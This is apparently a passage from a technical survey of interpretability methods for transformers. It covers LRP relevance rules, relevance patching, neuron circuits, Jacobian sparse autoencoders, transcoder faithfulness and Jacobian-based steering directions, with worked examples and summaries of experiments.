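Suppose a head has attention scores of 2 and 0 for two tokens, whose values are 1 and 0. The weights are 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.881. If its relevance is also 0.881, three treatments give these shares:

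| Treatment | Values | Query | Keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, nothing frozen | 0.881 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 1.301 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.881 | 0 | 0 | 0.881 |
| AttnLRP | 0.440 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.545 |

The first total is too high by 0.420, which is twice the covariance between the scores and the values under the attention weights. Ali and colleagues derive the same excess for a whole attention head whose scores and inputs average zero under those weights. They conclude that gradient times input can over- or underrepresent some heads.

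AttnLRP's total is too low because the softmax absorbs 0.335. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that a softmax over N tokens gives each a weight of 1/N even when all scores are zero, so part of its output, much like a bias, doesn't come from its inputs.

The softmax rule also gives different relevances when the same constant is added to every score, even though this doesn't change the attention weights or the output. Adding 10 to both scores changes their relevances from 0.105 and 0 to 0.630 and −0.525, and only the sum stays the same. A component shared by all the keys can add such a constant, so the division of relevance among the keys partly reflects something that doesn't affect the output.

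### Relevance as gradient times input

We can get most of these rules from ordinary backpropagation by freezing the right terms. For a linear layer, let g_j be the gradient of the score with respect to output z_j, and suppose R_j = g_j z_j. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to input x_i is Σ_j w_ij g_j. Multiplying by x_i and replacing g_j with R_j/z_j gives

R_i = Σ_j x_i w_ij R_j / z_j

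which is the linear rule without a stabilizer. For an activation function, freezing the ratio φ(z)/z makes the gradient with respect to z equal to that ratio times g. Multiplying by z gives g φ(z), the relevance of the output, so the identity rule holds as well.

Arras and colleagues prove the equivalence for each rule:

| Part of the model | Rule | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | In proportion to contributions | None |
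| Activation function | Identity | Freeze φ(z)/z |
| Product, half rule | Half to each factor | Freeze half of the product |
| Product, signal-take-all | All to one factor | Freeze the other factor |
| Normalization | Linear rule | Freeze the scaling factor |
| Softmax in AttnLRP | Gradient times input | None |

The code freezes half of a product ab by computing ½ab + [½ab], where the brackets mark a term treated as a constant during differentiation. This leaves the forward pass unchanged and halves the gradient.

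This version is simpler than computing relevance explicitly in each layer, and Arras and colleagues measured it as 1.5 to 2 times as fast for AttnLRP. It also shows how LRP relates to the detached Jacobian. If a model has no biases, the two methods differ only in how they treat products. The detached Jacobian gives all the credit to one factor, whereas LRP can split it between factors.

### Relevance patching

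Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced, replaces the gradient in attribution patching with the coefficient ρ from LRP:

estimated effect = ρ · (a_patch − a_original)

Here ρ is the gradient with the terms above frozen, so the method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Conservation doesn't guarantee that these estimates are accurate, so the case for RelP is empirical. Conservation means that ρ · a_original, summed over a layer, equals the original score. If we patch the whole layer at every position, the true result is the score on the other prompt. The sum of ρ · a_patch need not equal that score, because ρ comes from the gates of the original prompt.

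Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, swapping the two names to make the second prompt of each pair. They patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs in eight models, and computed the correlation between the estimated effects and those of real patching. Each cell below gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
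|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, counting the two models left out of the table. In GPT-2 Small, it largely fixed the first MLP layer's estimate, which Nanda had found unreliable. The results are much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the method may not work as well in models of the size people now study.

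Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze normalization and used the identity rule in every model. They also used the half rule in the Qwen and Gemma models, which have gated MLPs, but had no special rule for attention. They report only the combined effect of the rules. Much of RelP's gain in GPT-2 Small may come from the identity rule, because removing LayerNorm from that model had not reduced the error of attribution patching.

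The identity rule can help RelP reduce overshoot because it replaces a neuron's local slope with the slope of the line from the origin to the neuron's current point on the activation curve. For GELU, this slope always lies between 0 and 1 and equals the curve's average slope between those two points. When a neuron's pre-activation moves from 1 to −1, holding this slope fixed predicts that the output will fall by 1.68, which is closer to the true 1.00 than the gradient's 2.17. But when the pre-activation moves from −3 to 2, it predicts a rise of 0.007 instead of 1.96, so RelP can still miss changes in neurons that start out saturated.

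A high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, since it would still be 1 if every estimate were twice the true effect. A few large effects can also dominate the correlation. GIM, which uses similar rules for normalization and products but also changes the softmax, distorted the largest effects of single attention heads in Zhang and Wang's tests. The RelP experiment covered whole attention layers, so it doesn't rule out a similar problem with single heads. RelP is well supported for ranking layers and positions on IOI, but the top results still need to be checked by actual patching.

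### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP to challenge the common assumption that single neurons are poor units for explaining a model. Researchers who make this assumption often train sparse autoencoders to find better units.

They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In a typical pair of prompts, the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". For each of four sentence types, they scored neurons on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. They measured two things:

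- Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average activation. The ideal is 1.
- Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit itself is set to its average and the rest is left alone. The ideal is 0.

The choice of unit made the biggest difference. Earlier studies used the coordinates of an MLP's output as their "neurons". Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations before the last matrix, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so neurons, unlike output coordinates, are natural units of the computation.

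With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, but RelP closed that gap. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and computing the scores took one backward pass instead of ten. Unlike Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, Arora and colleagues also froze the attention weights. RelP improved the results only slightly for SAEs trained on MLP outputs and not at all for those trained on the residual stream, so its advantage depends on which units make up the circuit.

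In an earlier test on Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about neurons. About 100 SAE latents explained most of the same behavior, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. That test followed the earlier studies' setup, so the choice of unit may account for much of the disagreement. The models also differ in size and in whether their MLPs are gated.

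Arora and colleagues then scored the connections between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons. The best method froze the MLP layers between two neurons, so it measured only the direct effect of one on the other. Keeping about 10% of the connections preserved over 80% of the behavior.

They also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. The researchers used automatic descriptions to pick 23 of them and sort them into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the neurons in a group changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of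 50 such questions.

These interventions show that the selected neurons affect the answer as their labels suggest. They provide less evidence about the other 234 neurons, because the researchers chose the 23 for their meaningful descriptions and set the rescaling strength separately for each group. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a full circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence of sparse computation by neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the result probably isn't specific to Llama.

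The agreement experiment supports RelP as a way to select neurons because the final test used real interventions on the original model. It doesn't validate each neuron's score, because a set of 200 neurons can work well even if the scores rank them in the wrong order.

### Disagreement with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one input at a time and measures how much the output falls. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used it to test relevance scores and found two sources of disagreement.

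The half rule depends on how the code groups a product. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. If the code computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 for each input in both cases, so shares that add up to 24 cannot match it.

The same thing can happen in a gated MLP. The SwiGLU neuron computes x₁σ(x₁)x₂. Treating x₁σ(x₁) as a single activation function assigns each input a relevance of 0.731. If the code instead multiplies x₁ by σ(x₁)x₂ and applies the half rule twice, x₁ gets 1.097 and x₂ gets 0.366. Both versions compute the same output, and in both the relevances sum to 1.462.

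You et al. tested the effect of grouping on two small attention networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and no softmax, and they computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other and close to zero with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so consistency between equivalent networks doesn't guarantee accuracy.

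The second source is the softmax. You et al. compared AttnLRP with the frozen-attention version of LRP in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, on two sets of movie reviews, SST (short sentences) and IMDB (long reviews). They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two output curves, which is larger when the ranking is better.

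| Scores | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention frozen | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, freezing attention more than doubled the correlation, with most of the gain coming from the middle and later layers. On IMDB, it made little difference. You et al. call the softmax rule a major source of error, but freezing attention also gives the values all the relevance instead of half, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

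The removal gaps also show that leave-one-out is not always the right standard for judging relevance scores. On IMDB, its ranking did less than half as well as either version of LRP when tokens were removed cumulatively, probably because of redundancy. If a long review calls a film "dull" five times, deleting one of them changes little, so leave-one-out gives each a low score even though together they decide the prediction. A relevance score can therefore be a good guide to which tokens matter as a group even if it poorly estimates the effect of removing one token.

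### Comparing relevance with the grammatical subject

Arras and colleagues compared decomposition methods on about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Each sentence has at least one misleading noun between the subject and the verb, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet". They counted a method as successful if it ranked the true subject among the two highest-scoring tokens, and used only sentences where the model chose correctly.

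The ALTI-Logit method divides the final logit among the outputs of all attention and MLP layers. It traces the attention outputs back to the tokens but leaves the MLP outputs undivided, so it doesn't need a rule for passing relevance through an MLP.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
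| LRP, attention frozen | 68.8% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

Ordinary gradient times input did slightly worse than random scores in GPT-2 Small, so freezing terms helps. AttnLRP performed best in Llama, but the best method in GPT-2 didn't pass relevance through the MLPs at all. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. AttnLRP and the older version of LRP handle products differently, and Llama's gated MLPs contain products too, so AttnLRP's advantage there may not come entirely from attention.

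In BERT, AttnLRP found the subject more often than frozen attention did, but it agreed less with leave-one-out on movie reviews. The two tests measure different things, since the subject test measures whether a map matches the grammar and only indirectly whether it matches the model's computation. A model might choose the right verb partly from other words, and an accurate map would then score lower for assigning relevance to those words.

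*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that relevance maps for transformers also need to account for position. In the tests by Ali and colleagues, the input embeddings already included position information, so a token's score combined the relevance of the word with that of its position. In GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each embedding, taking the dot product of the gradient with each vector separates the two. Llama instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Freezing attention gives queries and keys no relevance, so position gets none either, even if the model attended to a token only because it was the previous one.

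### Checks before trusting a relevance map

LRP refers to several methods, so a reader first needs to know which rule a study used for products, attention and normalization. Two LRP maps of the same Llama model can differ because one was computed with the MLP gates frozen and the other by splitting relevance between each gate and the value it multiplies.

Checking conservation, like checking the exact reconstructions in the previous section, tests whether the code is correct, not whether the explanation is good. With all biases set to zero, the token relevances should add up to the score, except in AttnLRP, where the softmax absorbs part of the total.

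An attribution map should also depend on what the model learned. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that in image models, maps can stay similar after researchers replace the trained weights with random ones, even though the paths that produce the maps have changed. Researchers can check for this with little extra work by repeating the analysis with some layers randomized. If the map barely changes, it may mostly reflect the input or the architecture.

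Computing the map under a second reasonable set of rules is also useful. For example, attention can be frozen in one map and handled with AttnLRP in the other, or the MLP gates can be given half the credit in one and none in the other. A conclusion that holds under only one set of rules depends on a convention and needs other support.

The last check is an intervention that matches the claim. Testing whether one token or neuron caused an output requires patching or removing it alone. Testing whether a set of neurons carries a behavior requires keeping only that set and then removing only that set, as Arora and colleagues did. Both tests should include a random set of the same size for comparison, because removing any 200 neurons might do some damage.

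## Learning features that an MLP connects sparsely

The methods described so far start from a fixed set of neurons or latents and trace how an MLP connects them, but there are often too many connections to follow. In GELU-2L, for example, one second-layer latent seemed to depend on hundreds of first-layer ones. An alternative is to choose the latents so that each one after the MLP depends on only a few before it. Farnik and colleagues compare this to writing readable code, since a programmer can reason about a function with 5 arguments but would struggle with one that has 32,000.

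In an early experiment on Pythia-70M, researchers looked for such connections by training ordinary SAEs before and after each MLP, then fitting a matrix to predict the second set of latents from the first, with a penalty on the size of its weights. One output latent responded to "former", "old" and "young", and its prediction was a weighted sum of three input latents, one for each word, with weights of 0.26, 0.23 and 0.10. Without the penalty, a matrix predicted 78% to 99% of the latents in each layer almost as well as a small MLP did, though the cutoff for "almost as well" was arbitrary. Because the weights are a best fit over many inputs, they show which latents tend to occur together, which may differ from what the MLP does when one latent changes.

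### Penalizing the Jacobian between latents

Jacobian SAEs, which Farnik and colleagues introduced in 2025, are trained partly to find features that the MLP connects sparsely. The method trains two SAEs together, one on the MLP's input x and one on its output y. Both are TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero.

To get from the input latents to the output latents, we decode the input latents into a vector, run the MLP on it and encode the result. The Jacobian J of this whole function has one entry for each pair of latents, J_ij, which is the rate at which output latent i changes with input latent j. The loss is

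loss = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

Here x̂ and ŷ are the two SAEs' reconstructions, MSE is the mean squared error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ to zero gives two ordinary SAEs.

A penalty on absolute values favors a few large entries over many medium ones. In the two-neuron example, the Jacobian at (1, 1) is (1.583, −0.5). If two input latents point along the two coordinates, the absolute values of their entries add up to 2.083. If they instead point along (0.954, −0.301) and (0.301, 0.954), the entries are 1.660 and 0, so the penalty is lower and only one connection remains. A penalty on squares would be the same for both pairs, because the squares of the entries add up to 2.76 in each case.

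The SAEs could also lower the penalty by rescaling their latents. Doubling a latent's activation and halving its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the effect of each unit of activation on the output. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by resetting every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step.

The first design ran the MLP on the input SAE's reconstruction, which made training unstable because the output SAE's data changed whenever the input SAE did. The final version runs the MLP on the real activation instead.

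### Computing only the active entries

A model with a 1,000-dimensional residual stream might have SAEs with 32,000 latents each. The Jacobian then has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But only k latents are active on each side, so with k = 32, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token matter, about a millionth of the total.

For this shortcut to be exact, every entry that involves an inactive latent must be zero. An inactive output latent normally stays at zero when the input changes slightly, but raising an inactive input latent slightly above zero would add its direction to the decoded vector. Farnik and colleagues therefore apply the TopK selection to the input latents a second time, before decoding. This doesn't change the latents' values, since only k of them are nonzero, but it blocks small increases in the inactive ones, so the derivatives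 with respect to those latents are zero.

For a plain MLP, the remaining k × k block has a short formula:

J_active = (E W_out) diag(φ′(z)) (W_in D)

The columns of D are the decoder directions of the active input latents, and the rows of E are the encoder directions of the active output latents. The product of the factors between E and D is the MLP's Jacobian. Computing the formula takes three matrix multiplications, while automatic differentiation would need k backward passes.

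This block can't show suppression, where an input latent keeps an output latent switched off. The output latent is inactive, so the pair has no entry, even though removing the input latent would switch the output latent on.

### Results on Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, mostly with k = 32 and 300 million tokens of text. In a shorter timing test on Pythia-70M, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the Jacobian penalty adds about 9% to the training time.

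The pairs had far fewer large Jacobian entries than ordinary SAEs. The best compromise was a λ of about 0.5 in Pythia-410M and about 1 in Pythia-70M. These values made the Jacobian much sparser, and replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than with ordinary SAEs. When λ was above 1, quality fell, almost entirely in the output SAE. With λ fixed at 1, the middle layers generally did worse than the early and late ones, so each layer may need its own value.

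A penalty on the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries might shrink every entry without making the Jacobian sparse. To check this, Farnik and colleagues compared several norms of the Jacobian. The sum of absolute values fell, but norms that depend mostly on the largest entries stayed about the same. The penalty therefore shrank mainly the weak connections, as sparsity requires.

The latents were also about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs, according to an automated score. A language model describes what activates a latent, and the score measures how well the description predicts which highlighted tokens activate it. This is only weak evidence that the latents reflect what the model computes, because Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, often found similar scores for SAEs on trained models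 and SAEs on models with random weights. In the random models, the latents tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to describe.

Farnik and colleagues found that the Jacobian was sparser in trained models than in random ones with both kinds of SAE, and that the penalty increased sparsity much more in the trained models. This suggests that the sparsity reflects something the model learned. However, they counted entries above fixed thresholds, so part of the difference could come from random weights changing the size of all the entries.

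### From a sparse Jacobian to a sparse computation

A Jacobian entry of zero only means that a small change in the input latent has no effect. In the two-neuron example, the latent along (0.301, 0.954) has an entry of 0 and an activation of 1.255. Subtracting 1 from its activation raises the output from 0.841 to 1.014, although the Jacobian predicts no change.

Farnik and colleagues tested changes of this size in Pythia-410M. They subtracted 1 from an input latent, whose median activation was 2.5, and measured the change in an output latent. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the size of the change almost exactly matched the size of the Jacobian entry.

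Pairs with almost no connection may account for much of this agreement. The table shows the average size of an entry over the tokens on which both latents were active, and how much it varied between those tokens.

| Model and layer | Median size of an entry | Median standard deviation across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0022 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0011 |
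| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |

For the median pair in Pythia-410M, the Jacobian predicts a change of 0.0007, while some of the strongest connections in the same layer have entries of about 0.4. Predicting no change would therefore also be nearly right for most pairs. The table counts each pair once, however often it occurs, so the entries in the 97.7% test may have been somewhat larger. But that test doesn't show how accurate the Jacobian is for strong connections, and because it compares only sizes, it doesn't check whether the predicted change had the right sign. The relative error for the strongest 1% of entries would be more informative.

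Farnik and colleagues also varied one input latent from 0 to at least 5 while holding the others fixed, and classified 10,000 of the resulting curves. Of these, 88% were linear, 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU and 2% had neither shape. A JumpReLU is zero below a threshold, then jumps up and continues as a straight line. A flat line counts as linear, so the 88% includes unconnected pairs. Jacobian SAEs produced more linear curves than ordinary SAEs did. The penalty may lead to directions along which the MLP is more linear, or it may only flatten more of the curves.

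The jumps must come from the output SAE, which sets a latent to zero when it drops out of the k largest. The MLP can't produce them because GELU is smooth. These jumps account for many of the failures in the subtraction test. In Pythia-70M, 2.1% of pairs had an entry near zero but a large change in the output latent. Typically, the input latent was already close to the jump, and subtracting 1 switched the output latent off.

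These failures may be due more to the SAE than to the MLP. If an output latent is barely among the top 32, a slight change in any of the 32 input latents could push it out, so one such output latent could cause many failures. The failures still matter to someone reading the connections, because 2.1% of 1,024 pairs is about 22 per token, which could be comparable to the number of strong connections a researcher would keep.

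Even if every curve were straight, the connections could differ between tokens. For example, the product ab is linear in a when b is fixed, but its slope is b. On a token where b is zero, a seems to have no connection to the output, while on another token it may be the main cause. Tests that change one latent at a time can't detect this. The median standard deviation in the table is only 25% to 38% of the median size, which is somewhat reassuring, but half of the pairs occurred on at most a handful of tokens, so these estimates are rough.

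The Jacobian also leaves out any part of the activation that the input SAE fails to reconstruct, because no input latent represents it. That part still goes through the MLP and can affect the output latents.

### Keeping only the strongest connections

A more direct test is to remove the weak connections and run the model. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) did this for pairs of SAEs in *SCALAR*. They ranked connections by integrated gradients and kept only the top n. For each output latent, they zeroed every input latent that had no remaining connection to it, decoded the rest, ran the MLP and recorded the output latent's value. They then continued the forward pass with the recorded values and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence. A pair's score is the area under the curve of this divergence against n, so lower is better.

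The main test used a four-layer model with only 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Across the MLP layers, Jacobian SAEs had a total score 8.5% lower than that of ordinary TopK SAEs, where lower is better. They scored 24.5% better in the second layer and 9.6% better in the third, but 14.1% worse in the last. In the first layer their score was about seven times as high, probably because λ was badly chosen, although both scores were very small.

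The gain is modest and comes from one tiny model. The score also gets worse when the SAEs reconstruct activations poorly, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of sparser connections. The score is still better evidence than a count of Jacobian entries, because it measures the effect of removing whole connections.

### Gated layers and larger parts of the model

The original Jacobian SAEs work on one MLP layer at a time, and only on MLPs without gating. Farnik and colleagues expect them to extend easily to gated MLPs, and substituting a gated layer's Jacobian into their formula takes only a little more computation. But a gated neuron multiplies two values computed from its input, so a latent that affects both can change the neuron's activation roughly in proportion to the square of the latent's value. The linearity results may therefore not carry over, and the tests would have to be repeated on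 a gated model.

Fillingham and colleagues extended the formula to include the residual connection around the MLP and the normalization before it. They replaced LayerNorm with DynamicTanh, a scaled tanh function applied to each coordinate separately, because LayerNorm mixes coordinates, which made their calculation too large. The replacement may be unnecessary, because multiplying LayerNorm's Jacobian by a decoder direction takes only a few operations per coordinate.

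Jacobian SAEs did not train effectively across whole transformer blocks, which include attention. For these blocks, Fillingham and colleagues proposed Staircase SAEs, in which each SAE reuses the latents of all earlier SAEs and adds new ones. Staircase SAEs improved on TopK SAEs by 63% on a relative score, which divides the area by the number of possible connections, but the area itself was 29% worse. The overall improvement comes entirely from this division, because Staircase SAEs have 2 to 20 times as many possible connections, depending on the block.

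### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder avoids the MLP's Jacobian by replacing the MLP with a wider, sparser network. In the version by Dunefsky and colleagues, its output is

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

and its training loss is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ₁ × (sum of the units' activations)

Each unit reads one direction, a row of W_enc, and writes one direction, a column of W_dec. The direct contribution of an earlier unit to a later one is therefore the earlier unit's activation times the dot product of its write direction with the later unit's read direction. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so a researcher can compute the dot products once and reuse them for every input, whereas a Jacobian SAE needs a new matrix for each token.

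Without knowing which were which, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder units and 38 of 50 SAE latents from Pythia-410M interpretable. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and prediction loss. But the researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

Other replacements use units that do more than read and write one direction. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) introduces one whose units each apply a full-rank linear map, and reports a much better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders achieve. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe a closely related design in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*.

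A connection in a Jacobian SAE shows which input features the original MLP used to compute an output feature. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so although a transcoder unit shows that the MLP does something related to a concept, the connections between units belong to the transcoder. Farnik and colleagues consider the two methods too different for a meaningful numerical comparison. The main risk with a transcoder is that it may produce the right output through a different computation from the MLP's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this for transcoders that write to several layers, but it can also happen within a single layer.

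### Comparing the Jacobians of an MLP and its replacement

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that returns the absolute value of each coordinate. When the point (1, 1, 1, 0, …) appeared often in the training data, the transcoder learned a unit for that point that the original layer doesn't have, because using one unit there was sparser than using three.

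Suppose this unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to each of the first three coordinates. At the repeated point, the transcoder and the original layer both output (1, 1, 1). If x₁ rises to 1.1, the original layer outputs (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). For these coordinates, the original layer's Jacobian at the repeated point is the identity matrix, while the transcoder's is a matrix of ones.

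Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder. Computing both in full would take too much time, so the penalty compares J_MLP v with J_TC v for random vectors v, which gives the same result on average, up to a constant. Adding the penalty removed the memorized unit in this example. Olah presents the result as very preliminary and notes that a transcoder could lower the penalty artificially by learning units with large weights and very negative biases, which add steep slopes while barely activating.

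Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of existing transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace. They treated the two matrices as long lists of numbers and computed their cosine similarity, a measure they took from Lindsey and colleagues. They also split the transcoder's units into two groups, according to whether a unit's read and write directions both had a cosine above 0.7 with those of a single MLP neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the results were approximately:

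| Transcoder units included | Cosine similarity with the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All units | 0.3 |
| Only close copies of neurons | 0.3 |
| All other units | 0.05 |

The squared cosine is the share of the MLP Jacobian's squared entries that the best rescaling of the other matrix accounts for. This share is about 9% for the full transcoder and 0.25% for the units that don't copy a neuron. Even the smaller share corresponds to a cosine of about 0.05, far above the 0.0004 or so that is typical for two random matrices of this size.

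For comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski pruned the original MLP to its most active neurons, keeping as many as the transcoder had active units. In late layers, the pruned MLP's similarity matched or exceeded the transcoder's, often by 0.1 to 0.2. With a trained linear map correcting their output, the pruned MLPs also changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct must therefore have little effect on predictions.

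The low similarity doesn't prove that the other units are wrong, because a correct unit can also score low. Suppose ten neurons with perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions together carry one feature. A transcoder unit could read the sum of their input directions and write the sum of their output directions. For changes along the feature, it can respond exactly as the neurons do, but the cosine between its Jacobian and theirs is only 1/√10, or about 0.32, because the neurons also respond to other changes. Olah expects this problem in real models, so he advises against aiming for a perfect match.

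Cosine similarity also gives every input direction equal weight, including those along which real activations hardly vary. Training a transcoder on real text does little to make it match the MLP along those directions. A more relevant test would compare J_MLP v with J_TC v, where v is the difference between two real activations or a direction along which a researcher plans to change the activation.

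Repeated training gives separate evidence that many of the other units are arbitrary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders of about 256,000 units each, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 20,400 units in one had a close match in the other, and about 12,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million units, the number of matches rose only to about 22,000. In one TopK transcoder, many of the units that didn't copy a neuron also stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48.

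Transcoder units can still represent concepts that single neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched Gemma 3 4B for units that detect common word pairs such as "social security". For 76% of the pairs, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder unit contained the pair, compared with close to zero for single neurons. A transcoder unit can therefore detect a concept well without describing how the MLP computes its output.

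In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of transcoder units that copied known arithmetic neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, which supports the copied neurons' role in addition. The Jacobian comparison covers only small changes, as Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge, so it can't measure how well a transcoder predicts the effect of removing a feature entirely. Testing this requires making the same change in the original model and in the replacement, then comparing the results.

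## Finding steering directions from singular vectors of layer-to-layer Jacobians

A Jacobian can also suggest steering vectors to try. The Jacobian from an early (source) layer to a later (target) layer describes how adding a small vector at the source changes the activations at the target. Its right singular vectors with the largest singular values are the directions in which a small change at the source changes the target most. Researchers add vectors in these directions to the source activations and see how the model's output changes.

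Most steering vectors come from labeled examples instead. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) records activations for answers that show a behavior and for answers that don't, then averages the differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

s = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the two answers to question x, and a is the activation at the chosen layer. The researcher has to know in advance which behavior to look for. Singular vectors need only a prompt, so they can reveal behaviors that nobody expected. The drawback, which *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out for a similar method, is that an unsupervised search may not find the behavior one wants.

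Golden steered with a detached Jacobian, but the methods below use the ordinary Jacobian because they depend on how the model responds to a change.

### MELBO's search over finite steps

The idea grew out of MELBO (short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors"), which Andrew Mack introduced in 2024. MELBO doesn't use a linear approximation. It adds a vector θ of fixed length R at the source layer, runs the model, and adjusts θ by gradient ascent to make the change at the target layer as large as possible. For one prompt, it maximizes

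Σ_t ‖Z_t(θ) − Z_t(0)‖^p, with ‖θ‖ = R

where Z_t(θ) is the target activation at token position t. The exponent p is usually 2. A higher value, such as 4, favors vectors that cause large changes at a few positions. The search finds a local maximum, so different random starts can give different vectors. To get a varied set, Mack trained them one at a time and usually kept each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones.

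A vector with a very small length R changes nothing, and one with a very large R produces gibberish. For most prompts Mack tried, a range of lengths in between changed the model's behavior while keeping the text fluent. Informally, random vectors of the same length seemed mostly to produce rephrasings of the original answer.

### Small steps and large steps

With p = 2 and a small R, the change at the target is approximately Jθ, so MELBO maximizes ‖Jθ‖². The solution is R times the first right singular vector of J. Changing R then changes only the length of the solution.

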